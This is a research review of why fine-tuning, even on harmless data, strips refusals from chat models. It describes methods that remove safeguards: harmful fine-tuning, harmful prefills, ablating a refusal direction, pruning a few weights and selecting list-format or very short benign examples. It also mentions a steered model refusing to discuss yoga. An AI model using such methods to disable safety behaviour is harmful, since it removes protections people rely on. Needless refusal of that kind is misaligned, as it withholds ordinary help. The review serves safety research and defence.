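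A hypothetical example shows how fine-tuning could make harmful answers much more common by changing only how answers begin. Since any single long answer is very improbable, let the first factor be the probability of a compliant opening and the second the probability that harmful content follows it. Suppose an aligned model opens compliantly 1% of the time and continues harmfully after 50% of those openings. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.5%. If fine-tuning raises the first probability to 40% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall rate rises fortyfold to 20%, even though the model is no more likely than before to continue harmfully after a compliant opening.

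The measurements fit this account well when the training data is openly harmful. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of 64. The loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the fine-tuned model also diverged most from the original. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The training answers begin by complying with harmful requests, so training on them should make such openings more likely.

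### Why benign data might disturb the opening

Benign data contain no harmful requests, so explaining their effect takes another step. Qi and colleagues noticed that chat models also learn set phrases for ordinary requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Training data for a specific task usually leave these out. The answers are just summaries in Samsum, a set of conversations with summaries, and just queries in SQL Create Context, which pairs questions with database queries.

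A chat model that gives "Sure" a very high probability as its first word gives the first word of a summary with no polite opening a very low one, so that word adds a lot to the loss. When the researchers measured the gradients for Llama-2-7B-Chat on these two datasets, the first few tokens again produced by far the largest ones. They hypothesize that the resulting large updates overshoot, replacing the polite opening on summaries and queries but also disturbing the refusal openings that belong in the same positions on harmful requests.

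The timing is consistent with this. After ten updates, the harmfulness rate had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% on SQL and 22.1% on Samsum. After full training, which took more than 600 updates, it was 14.9% and 25.5%. So about 90% of the increase on SQL and 86% on Samsum came in the first ten updates, when the gradients at the opening tokens were largest.

But a model changes fastest at the start of fine-tuning in many respects, so early damage doesn't show that the opening tokens are the cause. The gradients also come from summaries and queries. They show where the new task pushes the model to change, but linking that to refusals of harmful requests requires a further assumption. The evidence for benign data is less direct than for harmful data, where Qi and colleagues measured how the model's predictions had changed on harmful requests. They present their account of benign data as a hypothesis.

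### Holding the first five tokens in place

If changes to the opening tokens cause the loss of refusals, then preventing those changes should prevent the loss. Qi and colleagues tested this with a new training loss, which at position t is

ℓₜ = −(2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · rₜ), where rₜ = log( π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The quantity rₜ measures how much more likely the target token has become since fine-tuning began. The formula looks forbidding, but its effect on training is simple. It multiplies the ordinary gradient at each position by a weight

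wₜ = 2σ(−βₜ · rₜ)

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. The number βₜ sets how quickly it shrinks. Take a token whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1, so that rₜ is about 4.6. With β = 2 the weight has dropped to about 0.0002, and learning at that position has practically stopped. With β = 0.1 the weight is still about 0.77. They used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all the rest, which holds the opening nearly in place and lets the model learn the task from the remaining tokens.

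This protection doesn't cover the first update, which is identical to ordinary fine-tuning because every weight starts at 1. The weights also never become negative, so the loss can stop pushing a token's probability up but cannot directly push it back down. To avoid damage before the constraint takes effect, training begins with a warm-up in which the learning rate climbs steadily to its full value over the first ten updates.

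They then ran the warm-up and the constraint separately, which shows what each one does. The table gives harmfulness rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 1.5%. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems. The last column combines a weak constraint (β = 0.1) on every token, including the first five, with the warm-up, which was on by default in the constrained runs.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Constraint and warm-up | Weak constraint throughout |
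|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 86.2% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

For harmful data the result is impressive. The warm-up alone does nothing, while the constraint and warm-up together bring the rate down from 88.9% to 4.6%. The best comparison is with the weak constraint, because those two runs differ only in how tightly they hold the first five tokens, and the rates are 4.6% and 86.2%. This is good causal evidence that training on harmful examples works through the opening of the answer. (The constraint also greatly reduced the harm from training a model to call itself perfectly obedient.)

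Qi and colleagues' conclusion from the ablation, that the safety gain comes mostly from the constraint, holds for the harmful data but not for the benign data. On Samsum, the benign dataset where ordinary training did the most damage, the constraint alone made no real difference, while the warm-up alone removed nearly all of the harm. On SQL, either was enough. Training on GSM8K did very little damage to begin with. Adding the constraint to the warm-up improved each of the three benign results by less than one percentage point, about the size of the variation between runs.

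### What warm-up says about benign training

A warm-up makes the first few updates smaller for all tokens, with no special effect on the opening of the answer. Its success suggests that benign fine-tuning breaks refusals because the first updates are too abrupt, which is consistent with the effects of learning rate and batch size in the 2023 experiments.

The optimiser may be part of the reason. Qi and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size. At the first update, the estimate comes from a single batch, so nearly every weight moves by about the full learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small. Large gradients at the opening tokens therefore can't have made the first update much bigger, but they could still have set its direction, since they dominate the total. Much of the original hypothesis would then hold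 in a different form. The opening tokens would determine where the model moves, and the missing warm-up would explain why it moves so far at once.

The warm-up protected refusals without preventing the model from learning its task. On a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, the Samsum model scored 51.9 with the warm-up and 51.7 without it, while the original chat model scored 25.5. On SQL, both versions scored 99.1. The warmed-up models had almost certainly stopped opening their task answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", since the extra words would have made them match the short reference answers less well. They still opened with a refusal on harmful requests.

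This rules out the simplest version of the first-token explanation, in which a model that learns to answer directly must forget how to refuse. The narrower claim that abrupt early updates to one kind of opening also affect the other is plausible, but the ablation doesn't establish it. A more direct test would fine-tune on Samsum without warm-up and exclude the first five tokens from the loss. Alternatively, it could put the model's own polite phrase before every summary, so that the opening would no longer be surprising. If refusals survived in these runs, the opening tokens would be responsible for the loss of refusals in ordinary fine-tuning.

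Gemma showed even less damage for the explanation to account for. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 2.0% on Samsum, 2.8% on SQL and 2.9% on GSM8K. It still learned the tasks, and its arithmetic accuracy rose from 28.5% to 63.3%. Gemma may be more robust than Llama, but Qi and colleagues also trained it with a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, a quarter of the rate for Llama. At that same low rate, training on the 100 harmful examples raised Gemma's harmfulness rate to 81.6%. Harmful and benign fine-tuning look like different problems here, because harmful data keep pushing the model towards compliance for as long as training lasts, whereas the damage from benign data seems to be a side effect that gentler training can mostly avoid.

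The warm-up alone also looks like the better choice for a developer with benign data. With it, the Llama model's accuracy on arithmetic was 41.6%, against 41.7% with ordinary training, while adding the constraint lowered accuracy to 37.4%. A company that lets strangers fine-tune its models has more reason to accept that loss, since it can't assume that their data are benign.

### Training refusals that start late

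The constraint protects the opening of the answer and leaves the rest as it was. Qi and colleagues also tried to reduce the second factor, so that a model could recover after a bad start. They trained the model on what they call "safety recovery examples". Each contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal that the model learns to produce from that point. The answer may therefore begin as a list of instructions and change to a refusal mid-sentence.

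They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests in this form. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise they drew it at random from 1 to 100. To keep the model's other behaviour steady, they mixed in harmless Alpaca instructions answered by the original chat model. The rate of harmful answers after a 40-token harmful prefill dropped from 57.0% to 4.5%, and general ability changed little.

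Training on longer harmful openings made the model more resistant to prefills. When the openings were at most five tokens long, a 40-token prefill still succeeded 41.8% of the time. With openings of up to 100 tokens, even a 160-token prefill succeeded only 6.7% of the time, so the resistance extended to prefills longer than any opening in the training data.

The new model also withstood benign fine-tuning much better than the original chat model, without a warm-up or a constraint. After ordinary training on Samsum, its harmfulness rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. After training on SQL, the rates were 3.8% and 15.4%. After the 100 harmful examples, the new model's rate was still very high, at 55.2%. Bach and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly. The trained model answered 21.4% of the harmful requests in another test set,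 AdvBench, while a version with safety-recovery training answered 4.4%. The rate was also 4.4% with their own method, which penalises tokens that the base model still prefers.

In the invented example, such a model would open compliantly 40% of the time but go on to harmful content in only 3% of those cases, for an overall rate of 1.2%. Depth alone may not explain the protection, because half of the recovery training consisted of ordinary refusals, which might have helped on their own. But Guo and colleagues gave a newer Llama model 256 extra ordinary refusals and found no protection, so the late refusals probably did contribute.

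A later experiment suggests the protection is fragile. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) took a Gemma-2-9B model with safety-recovery training and fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data from Alpaca. After 50 updates, its refusal rate following a 100-token harmful prefill fell from about 90% to about 10%.

Both results can be right because Qi and colleagues tested ordinary requests after benign training, while Zhang and colleagues tested answers that had already gone wrong. A model might keep its opening refusals but lose the ability to recover later. But the first-token explanation doesn't easily account for the second result, because the refusals that disappeared came a hundred tokens into the answer, far from the polite openings that Alpaca might have displaced. Benign fine-tuning can evidently change the second factor too, at least when the behaviour there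 is recently learned and a little unnatural.

Other newer training methods also affect more than the start of the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) kept the standard preference loss but ordered the examples from easy to hard and updated the reference model between stages. They report that this extends safety alignment beyond the first few tokens and lowers the rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar requests by 13.6 percentage points. If so, shallow alignment depends partly on how developers schedule the training and isn't an inevitable result of the loss function. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and finds that divergence from the base model stays high throughout the answer on safety data and low on general data.

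Qi and colleagues point out that a high divergence doesn't guarantee safety, because it measures only how two models differ, not which is safer. The divergence also may not be spread evenly across the reply. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the conversation and then commits to a decision. The divergence builds up during the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Overwriting the decision can make the reply safer or less safe. So a short stretch of text still determines what follows, but it now comes after some reasoning instead of at the first word.

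### Whether an opening chooses a speaker

If five words can make a base model refuse, and training on harmful examples works mainly by changing the first five tokens of the answer, then refusal seems at first to be a small, separate part of the assistant that fine-tuning can remove.

The character reading fits the same facts about as well. Starting the answer with "I apologize", which contains no refusal, reduced the Llama base model's harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 14.4%. One explanation is that refusals commonly follow apologies. Another is that the apology introduces a polite, slightly formal speaker who is unwilling to help with crimes, and the model continues in that speaker's voice. Marks and colleagues would expect the second. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it measured only harm. A more informative test would give the base model an opening in the same voice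 that refused nothing, then check whether it also became, say, more cautious about medical advice or more willing to admit uncertainty.

The opening of an answer determines more than whether the model refuses. Qi and colleagues cite two earlier findings from outside safety research. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the differences between aligned and base models fade as an answer goes on, and Zhang and Wu (2024) found that fine-tuning teaches topic and style mainly at the beginning of a text. If a model's manner is also set at the start, damage there could affect both manner and refusal at once.

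Bach and colleagues offer tentative evidence that safety training changes how a model writes in general. They listed the tokens that a base model still rated more highly than an aligned one on harmful material. Most were line breaks, brackets, ellipses and ordinary words, and few were harmful in themselves. They infer that alignment shifts the model's general writing habits, but only partly. However, they compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of release.

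The most suggestive evidence comes from inserting a marker rather than an opening phrase. Zhang and colleagues interrupted harmful answers with the part of the chat template that announces the assistant's turn. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, Gemma-2-9B-IT normally refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests. When the marker was inserted periodically, it refused 90.8%. The marker names the speaker but doesn't mention harm or refusal, which seems to fit the character reading. However, it also puts the model back at the start of an answer, where safety training taught it to refuse, so the removal reading can explain the result too.

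The warm-up experiment may be the better guide, and it counts against a simple version of the character reading. Two Llama models trained on the same Samsum summaries learned to write them equally well, but one ended with a harmfulness rate of 23.4% and the other with 3.8%. If the summaries had made the assistant a blunter, less careful character merely by implying such a speaker, both models should have changed in the same way. A defender of the character reading could reply that a persona might also survive gentle training and break under abrupt training, but then the content of the examples would no longer explain the change.

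These two models would also make a good test of how abrupt training affects the assistant's other behavior. If the model that lost more refusals had also become more flattering or less candid, the training would have changed more than refusal.

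## Which harmless examples do the damage

Some harmless datasets do more damage than others. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat lost far more refusals after training on conversation summaries than after training on school arithmetic. Examples within a single dataset also differ. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) identified 100 ordinary Alpaca examples that did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones. If these examples share an answer format, or change the weights unusually strongly, then the lost refusals can be explained without a change of character. If they instead share a certain kind of speaker, that would support the character reading.

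### Ranking examples by closeness to harmful ones

He and colleagues took ten harmful requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer, and compared the examples in Alpaca and Dolly with them in two ways. One way compared representations, meaning the network's final hidden state at the last token of each answer. They scored pairs of these states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and picked the harmless examples closest to the harmful ones.

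The other comparison used gradients. Let g(z) be the gradient of the training loss on example z. If one training step on a harmless example z, with learning rate η, changes the weights from θ to θ′, the loss on a harmful example z′ falls by about

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η · ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the inner product on the right is positive, and training on the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more likely. He and colleagues scaled the gradients to remove a bias towards short answers and computed them over only the first ten tokens.

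To test a selection, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on it, gave the model 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, and had GPT-3.5 judge the responses. Similarity to harmful gradients alone was a poor guide. The 100 most similar Alpaca examples led to a rate of 46.6%, compared with 53.1% for the 100 least similar. On Dolly the ranking was badly wrong, with 4.9% for the most similar and 47.9% for the least.

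So they added a second comparison, with safe replies to the same ten requests. The new score is

s(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩ = ⟨g(z), g_harm − g_safe⟩

where g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients for the harmful and the safe replies. The right-hand form shows that the score measures whether an example pushes the model away from refusing these requests and towards answering them. Suppose one example has an inner product of 0.30 with the harmful replies and 0.28 with the safe ones. Most of that similarity is to something the two kinds of reply share, perhaps just fluent English, and the score is only 0.02. An example with 0.05 and −0.10 scores 0.15 and ranks higher, although it is less similar to the harmful replies.

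With this two-sided score, the bottom 100 Alpaca examples led to a rate of only 3.8%. The table shows the rates for the top 100 and for other training sets.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 closest in representations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 with the highest two-sided gradient score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

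The original model's rate was 0%, and 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%. The Alpaca examples chosen with Llama 2 also damaged other models more than random examples did, so the selection doesn't depend on a quirk of one model. The examples picked by representation gave a rate of 57.0% on Llama-3-8B, against 25.9% for random examples, and 49.3% on Gemma-7B, against 34.2%.

These results are hard to explain by general forgetting. Training was the same for the top and bottom 100 examples, and neither set contained refusals for the model to rehearse. Yet the model answered two thirds of the harmful requests after training on one set and stayed almost as safe as before after training on the other.

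### Lists, sums and very short answers

The Alpaca examples whose representations were closest to those of harmful examples were all lists or bullet points. The examples picked by gradient were more varied, but 45 of the 100 asked for a list. When He and colleagues used hate speech instead of illegal activities as the harmful reference, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions. About half of the top picks from Dolly had answers that began as lists.

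They then chose examples by format alone. Using 100 random list examples from Alpaca led to a rate of 39.4%, and using 100 random math examples led to 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for a random mixture. But list and math examples also differ from others in subject matter. To separate the effect of format, they rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. This raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%.

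This is the best evidence that format does damage, because the requests and the substance of the answers stayed the same. Numbering a cooking tip doesn't suggest that its writer is less scrupulous. In the samples that He and colleagues print, the damaged models' answers to harmful requests also begin with "1.", where the refusal used to begin. The researchers conjecture the same mechanism. The test set may exaggerate the effect, since many AdvBench requests ask for instructions or a tutorial, which people often write as a list.

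The gradient score is also biased towards this kind of finding. It covers only the first ten tokens, so it could easily miss examples that do harm through their tone later in the answer. But the representation method has no such limit, and it picked out lists even more consistently.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, ranked examples without comparing them to anything harmful. They started with self-influence, ⟨g(z), g(z)⟩, the squared length of an example's gradient, which measures how strongly training on that example changes the weights. More than 90% of the top-ranked examples had very short answers, such as "Four" to a question about the strings on a violin. One was a leftover test entry whose whole answer was "Answer from Mike". Fine-tuning on these examples made Llama-2-7B-Chat more harmful, but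 it also reduced the model's replies to a word or two and lowered its MT-Bench score for general ability to about 1.6 out of 10.

Fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples with answers under four tokens again made the model much more harmful on the one HEx-PHI category tested, so short answers do damage even without the ranking. It's hard to see what "Answer from Mike" implies about anybody's attitude to crime, though defenders of the character reading could say that a speaker who answers everything in one word is blunt.

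Guan and colleagues then changed the score to favour longer answers. On HEx-PHI, where a judge rates responses from 1 to 5, the new selections averaged 3.47 on Alpaca and 3.71 on Dolly. Random examples averaged 1.13 and 1.21, and openly harmful data averaged 3.55. He and colleagues' two-sided method averaged 3.52 and 3.40 in the same test. A ranking with no information about harm therefore did as well as one built around harmful examples, which makes it less likely that harmless data do damage only because they resemble harmful data.

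Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found a similar result by sorting Alpaca into 20 clusters of examples with similar representations. Each cluster held a different question format. A random 100 examples from a list cluster did more damage than He and colleagues' top 100, by 15.7% on their measure. Hsiung and colleagues think the model overfits when its training examples are too much alike. That could be part of the explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the list format.

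A follow-up experiment by Guan and colleagues suggests that the damage is partly a new habit learned on top of the old refusals. They took a model already damaged by 100 selected examples and trained it on 2,000 harmless clinical questions. The model became safer as the learning rate rose, with average harmfulness falling from 3.39 at the lowest rate to 2.78 at the highest. If the model were simply forgetting whatever it didn't practise, a higher rate should have made it less safe, because the training included no refusals. Guan and colleagues suggest that it was forgetting the harmful pattern instead. But 2.78 is still far above the 1.31 of a model trained only on the clinical questions.

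### Changing the safety training instead

Hsiung and colleagues also kept the fine-tuning data fixed and varied the earlier safety training. They trained Llama 2 base models on general conversations mixed with safe answers to harmful prompts. They chose these answers from a pool of about 7,800, taking the ones most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the ones least similar, or a random set.

Models were slightly safer after fine-tuning when their safety data were unlike the later task. With 5,000 safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter model's harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI after Alpaca training was 44.7% for the most similar set and 39.7% for the least similar. After training on the Samsum conversation summaries, the rates were 39.0% and 35.7%. The largest gap on benign data was 10.3 points, for the 13-billion-parameter model on Samsum. But models with the less similar data had started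 about six points safer on average, so more than half of that gap may have existed before fine-tuning. The most similar set also did not always do worst. With only 1,000 safety examples, the random set had the highest rate after Alpaca training, at 56.3%.

The amount of safety data mattered more. After Alpaca training, the smaller model reached 32.3% if it had learned from the whole pool of safe answers and 55.3% if it had received no safety training. The model trained on 1,000 random safety examples ended up no safer than one with no safety training.

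The fine-tuning examples are identical within each of these comparisons, so neither their format nor their implied speaker can explain the differences. The small effect of similarity is consistent with new training overwriting refusals more easily when the model learned them on similar material, which is closer to removal or forgetting than to a change of character.

### How much gradient conflict matters

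Several researchers attribute the loss of refusals to gradient conflict, in which some harmless examples push the weights in directions that undo safety training. Guo and colleagues tested whether refusals are lost without such examples. They ranked Alpaca's examples by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful examples, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 least conflicting ones. The attack success rate was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. In a copy of the model with 256 extra refusals in its safety training, the rates were 54.2% and 83.0%.

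They conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't needed for it. Their results with Guan and colleagues' ranking also support this. The lowest-ranked examples gave 66.7% on the ordinary chat model. In the copy with about 10,000 extra refusals, the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

The conclusion holds for conflict as Guo and colleagues measured it, but their measure has a known weakness. As they describe it, their first ranking uses only similarity to harmful gradients, an approach that failed for He and colleagues. The bottom 100 examples in He and colleagues' ranking led to a rate of 53.1%, almost the same as the 52.7% here, and adding a comparison with safe replies lowered it to 3.8%. Guo and colleagues may therefore have picked examples that were unlike harmful ones but still pushed the model away from refusing. Repeating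 their test with both comparisons would settle this. The two studies also used different models, and Llama 3.1 may lose refusals under these settings whatever the examples are.

Training settings can matter as much as the choice of examples. Guo and colleagues found that 100 Alpaca examples did far less damage with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. He and colleagues found a rate of 41.0% after training on 100 random examples from GSM8K, the arithmetic dataset, while Qi and colleagues found only 3.3% after training the same model on GSM8K. The two studies used different tests, but He and colleagues also used a learning rate two and a half times as high.

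Gentle fine-tuning may do so little damage that the choice of harmless data hardly matters. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on several harmless datasets, and stopped each run when the loss reached the same level. The average success rate of adversarial prompts designed to get around refusals rose from 18.8% to 20.4% after training on Alpaca, 20.0% after electrical engineering data, and 21.7% after either legal or cybersecurity data. Measures such as toxicity and honesty also changed minimally, as one would expect from models that had hardly changed.

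Optimisers such as AdamW rescale gradients before updating the weights, so the size of an example's gradient isn't a reliable guide to the size of the update. This may partly explain why Guan and colleagues' lowest-ranked examples still did so much damage in Guo and colleagues' test.

### Answering what the model once refused

Most harmless examples ask for things the model was already willing to do. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless examples weaken refusal most when the model would initially have refused them and no surface cue explains the difference.

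In these cases the training acts on refusal directly, because it rewards an answer where the model would have declined. If a surface cue is available, the model can learn a narrow exception and keep refusing elsewhere. Without such a cue, it seems to learn to refuse less in general.

Among the studies of harmless examples, this result most favours the character reading. Under Marks and colleagues' rule, such training makes the assistant more like someone who helps with requests it used to decline. That seems to be a less cautious character, even if the help is harmless. But the removal reading predicts the same result, since repeated training against a refusal habit should weaken it. Separating the two would require checking whether the model also became less cautious in ways unrelated to refusing.

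The finding probably explains little of the damage from ordinary datasets, which contain few requests that a chat model would refuse. For example, it doesn't explain why putting "1." in front of an answer should matter.

### Format and speaker compared

Only some of these comparisons hold the format of the answers fixed.

| Comparison | Same format? | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: random Alpaca answers, before and after rewriting as lists | No | Format, with requests and substance unchanged | 13.0% and 55.5% |
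| He and colleagues: Alpaca lists, random and chosen by representation | Yes, broadly | Subject, wording and perhaps tone | 39.4% and 71.0% |
| He and colleagues: GSM8K examples with the lowest and highest gradient scores | Yes, broadly | Details of the problems and solutions | 19.4% and 53.4% |
| Hsiung and colleagues: Samsum after less and more similar safety data (13-billion model) | Yes, exactly | Earlier safety training | 70.0% and 80.3% |
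| Guan and colleagues: random and selected Dolly examples | No | Format, length and subject | 1.21 and 3.71 (average score) |
| Guo and colleagues: least conflicting and random Alpaca examples | No | Possibly format, length and subject | 52.7% and 76.2% |

The rewritten answers favour the removal reading, because changing the format while barely changing the speaker eliminated many of the model's refusals. The arithmetic comparison shows that broad format doesn't explain all the damage. All the examples are school problems with worked solutions, and it would be hard to argue that some suggest a more reckless tutor than others. Yet the highest-scoring set did far more damage than the lowest, although the results for the lowest varied a lot between runs. The model learned about equally well from both sets, with accuracies of 21.0% and 19.2%. The difference in damage presumably comes from some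 finer detail of wording, perhaps in how the solutions begin.

The results from the two sets of lists are more compatible with the character reading. The set chosen by representation did much more damage than the other. The examples that He and colleagues print from it are mostly brisk advice, such as five ways to motivate yourself or four ways to save money. They could do more damage because they look more like step-by-step instructions for a crime, which would again be a matter of format. Or the reason could be that they suggest an adviser who tells people what to do without asking why they want to know. He and colleagues didn't test which explanation is right.

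None of these studies ran the opposite of the list experiment, keeping the format fixed and changing only the speaker. A researcher could write two sets of answers to the same harmless requests, all as numbered lists with the same opening words and similar lengths. The speaker would mention risks and admit doubt in the first set and do neither in the second. If training on the second set reduced the model's refusals much more than identical training on the first, the format of the answers could not be the reason.

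## Where in the weights and activations refusal is lost

On the removal reading, refusal occupies a small part of the network, and benign fine-tuning disables that part. Work from 2023 and 2024 provides fairly good evidence that refusal is localized in this way. The claim that fine-tuning disables that part is harder to establish, because a model can stop refusing even when the weights that matter most for refusal stay fixed.

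### How compact refusal is

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama-2-7B-Chat for weights that matter for refusing and for little else. They scored each weight w by |w · ∂L/∂w|, which estimates how much the loss L on a set of examples would change if w became zero. They computed the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions, then picked the weights that ranked high only for refusals. Deleting these weights, fewer than 3% of the total, made the model comply with nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

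The result was similar for ranks, the simple components that add up to a weight matrix. Removing six of each matrix's 4,096 ranks raised the attack success rate to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

Part of this separation comes from the search, which excludes any weight that ordinary instructions need. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that ranked highest for refusals, regardless of what else those weights did, accuracy fell to about 35%. So the model refuses largely with weights that it also uses for other things, but removing a small specialised subset is enough to stop the refusals.

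Refusal looks compact in the activations too. As a token passes through the network, each layer reads a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these vectors over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference r between the two averages. They did this at several layers and token positions and kept the r that controlled refusal best. Then they removed that direction from every vector x in the network:

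x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In all 13 chat models they tried, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, this made the model much more likely to answer harmful requests. Adding r made the models refuse harmless ones. When asked for the benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't give any, because yoga can be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues measured little other damage from removing the direction. In the largest model of each of the five families, MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse. Preliminary experiments also suggest no change in the models' chat personality. This is the best evidence that refusal can be removed from an assistant without changing much else,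 although the finding on personality is tentative.

Removing the single direction does not always eliminate refusal. After the edit, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 79.9% of HarmBench's harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% when it had its default one. Something besides that direction evidently helps this model refuse.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could stand for harm or danger, which would fit the yoga answer. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that many directions, arranged in cones, can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a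 Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or too vague. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The study attributes this to a core of refusal features shared by all the kinds, alongside other features that shape the style of each. If benign fine-tuning damages the shared core, a model might also refuse less often when a request is beyond its abilities.

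### Thin changes over old abilities

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examined what fine-tuning does to small artificial models whose abilities the researchers knew exactly. In one task, the model can already count how often one letter occurs in a string, and fine-tuning teaches it to count another. If every training string has three more b's than a's, the model can count the a's as before and add three. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a wrapper. They could often remove a wrapper by deleting a few weights, which restored the old ability. A little further training on the original kind of data also restored it.

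They concluded that developers can accidentally remove a model's "safety wrapper" by fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. This was an extrapolation for chat models, since their experiments used artificial tasks and short children's stories. But if fine-tuning usually adds a thin wrapper and leaves earlier abilities in place, as the same finding suggests, then benign fine-tuning should do the same, and the ability to refuse should survive underneath.

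Of these three studies, only Wei et al. tested benign fine-tuning. They froze the weights ranked most important for refusals, trained the rest of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca examples, and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Share of weights frozen | Attack success rate, 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
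| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the refusal weights preserved almost no refusals after fine-tuning on 100 examples, even when two thirds of the weights could not change. This is evidence against the idea that benign fine-tuning works by overwriting the refusal weights. Wei et al. suggest that it instead creates new pathways that bypass the old mechanism. However, their training may have been unusually harsh. He et al. found a harmful compliance rate of only 13.0% after fine-tuning the same model on 100 random Alpaca examples, though they used a different judge. Freezing helped noticeably after ten examples, so it might protect more refusals under gentler training.

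### What the sharpness measurements show

Guo and colleagues tried to locate the damage with a quantity based on Fisher information, which describes how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. Suppose the weights move a short distance α in some direction. The resulting change in the model's refusals, measured as a KL divergence, is about

½ · λ · α²

where λ is the curvature in that direction. The sharpness of a weight matrix is its largest λ, the curvature in its most sensitive direction. If sharpness rises 11.2-fold, the same small move along that direction does 11.2 times as much damage, and a move only 30% as long does as much damage as the full move did before.

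They estimated sharpness from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals. For comparison, they used 100 questions from SciQ, a set of school science questions, and a model trained to answer them. In the baseline chat model, refusals depended on fewer directions than science answers did. On average, the most sensitive direction in each matrix accounted for 49.1% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27.1% for science answers. Extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals then reduced the sharpness for refusals roughly a hundredfold in most layers.

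After fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, the middle layers became even flatter. But in the last layer, sharpness in the matrix that writes the layer's result back to the residual stream rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science answers. The science model's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, while the model with the extra safety training lost most of its refusals. Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning makes the route from recognising harm to refusing it fragile near the output.

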